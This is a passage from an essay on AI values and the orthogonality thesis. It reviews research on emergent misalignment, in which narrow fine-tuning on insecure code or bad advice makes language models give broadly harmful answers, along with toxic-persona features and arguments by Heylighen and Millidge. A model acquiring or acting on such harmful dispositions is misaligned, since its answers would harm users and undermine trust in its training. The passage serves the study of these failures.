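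A correlation of 0.40 remained when the researchers used sentences matched for how surprising the model found them. This suggests that the models were not just marking down immoral and ungrammatical sentences because both are unusual. The researchers also identified a direction in the models' internal activity that tracked morality, and reversed the activity along it while the models were rating other things. At some layers of the network, the ratings of grammar and price then became more accurate, which is fairly strong evidence that moral information was interfering with those ratings.

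Large closed models didn't show the effect in their ratings, but some smaller closed ones did for prices. The number of parameters didn't predict it. Three models had the same overlap in their internal activity before they were trained in how to behave, so that training isn't needed to produce it. Cho and colleagues suspect that models pick it up from text in which people use "good" for many different things.

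A model has to judge outcomes before it can pursue them, so errors in judgment can affect how it acts on its goals, even though misjudging the price of a watch isn't the same as having a goal. If a machine judged stamps to be worth less whenever they were near badly made paperclips, it wouldn't act on the two separate goals its designers intended, even if they combined the goals by simple addition.

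### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models they had trained on a narrow task, writing code with hidden security flaws, began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) recounts that similar training on comparison data didn't have this effect. Researchers call the result emergent misalignment, and others have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in art.

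A simple model shows how this kind of spread could happen. Suppose a machine's liking for badges is a general liking for metal goods plus a specific liking for badges. Its liking for paperclips is the same general liking plus a specific liking for paperclips. An engineer trains it to value badges 2 points less. Both parts of its liking for badges contribute equally, so the gradient is the same for both and each falls by 1. The machine now also values paperclips 1 point less, although no training example mentioned them. Its liking for stamps, which aren't metal, stays the same.

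This model predicts that the effect will spread mostly to things the machine treats as similar. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of this kind in real models in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any harmful training, they measured how far a model's internal activity on each of 822 questions was from its average activity on the training examples. They then trained the model and used another model to rate how evil its answers were. Questions closer to the training examples tended to get worse answers, with an average correlation between distance and rating of −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. The models showed almost no such pattern before the harmful training.

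That figure probably overstates how well we could predict any single answer, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 questions. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the effect was broad but uneven, and that they could predict it from a model's internal activity before the narrow training. They tried several training schedules, looking for one that taught the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere, and found no strong examples.

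Researchers disagree about what the model learns. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature that did more than any other to steer a model towards misalignment. The feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the text the model had learned from. This suggests that the narrow training makes the model play a villain, and so behave badly in every setting.

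Li and colleagues reject this account. If the two effects were the same, they would expect the harmfulness of an answer to be linked to its distance from the training examples, but they found no such link when they prompted models to act as evil characters. They also compared the internal changes behind the misbehaviour. In one model, the changes caused by bad medical advice and bad financial advice pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.77, but those caused by bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction to try to suppress the harm from medical advice, the model got worse.

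This is strong evidence against a single "evil" direction shared by every misaligned model, but weaker evidence against personas in general. Different training data might bring out different characters, and some data might change a model's behavior without working through a character.

The effect is also more fragile than it first appeared. In Li and colleagues' tests, rewriting the training examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into code with the same content, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. Rao and Gong's team trained models alternately on harmful and sound financial advice. At first, 40 sound examples seemed enough to realign a misaligned model, and further harmful training didn't bring the problem back. But the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once the lengths matched, harmful training could misalign the model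 again. The team reproduced the effect, but these results led them to doubt that it is as robust as earlier work had claimed.

These experiments show that trainers can't count on changing one kind of behaviour without affecting others, but none shows that a model acquired a terminal goal of doing harm. Cho and colleagues suggest that the two findings are connected, and that the effects of harmful training may spread because models represent different kinds of value close together from the start. They haven't yet tested this.

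### Knowledge and values learned together

If a model's values are mixed up with everything else it learns, perhaps we shouldn't treat its capability and goals as separate. Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn knowledge and values from the same text in the same way. A model that predicts how a person would continue a sentence has to reflect both what people believe and what they approve of. A model asked to design a better paperclip factory wouldn't suggest using human flesh, because nothing in ordinary writing makes that a plausible next step.

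He thinks this mixture also makes the models capable. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, far too many for any computer to score one by one. People cope with such problems because their values direct their attention to what matters, and language models learn that filter from human writing. A machine that kept its intelligence separate from its values would lack this filter and never finish considering its options.

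The first part of this argument is a plausible account of how current models learn, but it doesn't follow that a model's values will stay decent. Human writing contains plenty of villains, and the "toxic persona" feature was most active on that sort of text. Emergent misalignment is also a problem for the argument, since a modest amount of extra training can make a model give harmful but coherent answers. A model's values can therefore change without a matching change in its knowledge, even if it learned both together.

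The second part supports Taylor's point that real agents need shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the shortcuts must carry human values. A chess program ignores most possible moves because they are bad for winning, and a paperclip machine could ignore most possible plans because they produce few paperclips. So Bostrom's claim still holds as a claim about which agents are possible. The idea that an engineer first builds an intelligence without values and then types in its goals is less plausible, because a language model trained on human writing has some values before anyone chooses them.

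### The cost of keeping goals separate

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge distinguishes two meanings of orthogonality. Orthogonality *in design* means we could build a system to pursue any goal, and orthogonality *at runtime* means a single system could switch goals while working. His argument that separation is inefficient is about orthogonality at runtime.

A system with full runtime orthogonality has three parts: a model of the world, a planner that works out what each action would lead to, and a reward function that scores the results. An engineer could change the reward function from 2*p* + *s* to *p* + 2*s*, and the system would immediately start making different plans. But planning is slow. If the system has 10 options at each of 6 steps, it must compare a million plans before every decision.

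A simpler machine would learn from experience which action usually scores well, and then take that action. It might learn to turn every piece of metal it saw into a paperclip. This takes hardly any computation, but the machine no longer contains the rule 2*p* + *s*, so the engineer would have to retrain it to change the exchange rate.

Real systems tend to be somewhere between these extremes. Millidge accepts that the drawbacks of flexibility don't refute orthogonality as a claim about what can be designed. But his argument undermines the assumption that a trained system has a set of goals and weights that someone could find and edit.

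Language models are an awkward case because they switch tasks whenever a user types a new request. A commenter on the essay suggested that they have a limited kind of runtime orthogonality, meaning they can pursue any goal that would be plausible in their training data, which covers most goals a human might have. That seems a fair description of how models follow instructions, but it applies less well to the values they bring to every request, which a user can't simply replace.

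### When the values disagree

The trainers' formula gives each objective a fixed weight, but a model that has learned from millions of writers may not apply any fixed weights. Heylighen argues that a language model's values don't reduce to one utility function. The model can give different answers in different conversations, and those answers may imply inconsistent values. He compares this to a person who eats freely when hungry and remembers the diet afterwards.

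Heylighen regards the inconsistency as a strength, because when one value favours an extreme solution, competing values hold it back. Muraven hoped for the same effect, but neither offers experiments on machines. The existing evidence is mixed. Larger models' fairly consistent rankings fit badly with the claim that no single function describes them, and the models in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's long tasks didn't reliably balance their objectives.

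Competing values can restrain each other only if they don't all fail at once. If a model's honesty, kindness and respect for the law depended on largely separate parts of the network, damage to one would leave the other two in place. If they all relied on the same internal sense of what is good, training that weakened it would weaken all three, and having several values would make the model little safer than having one.
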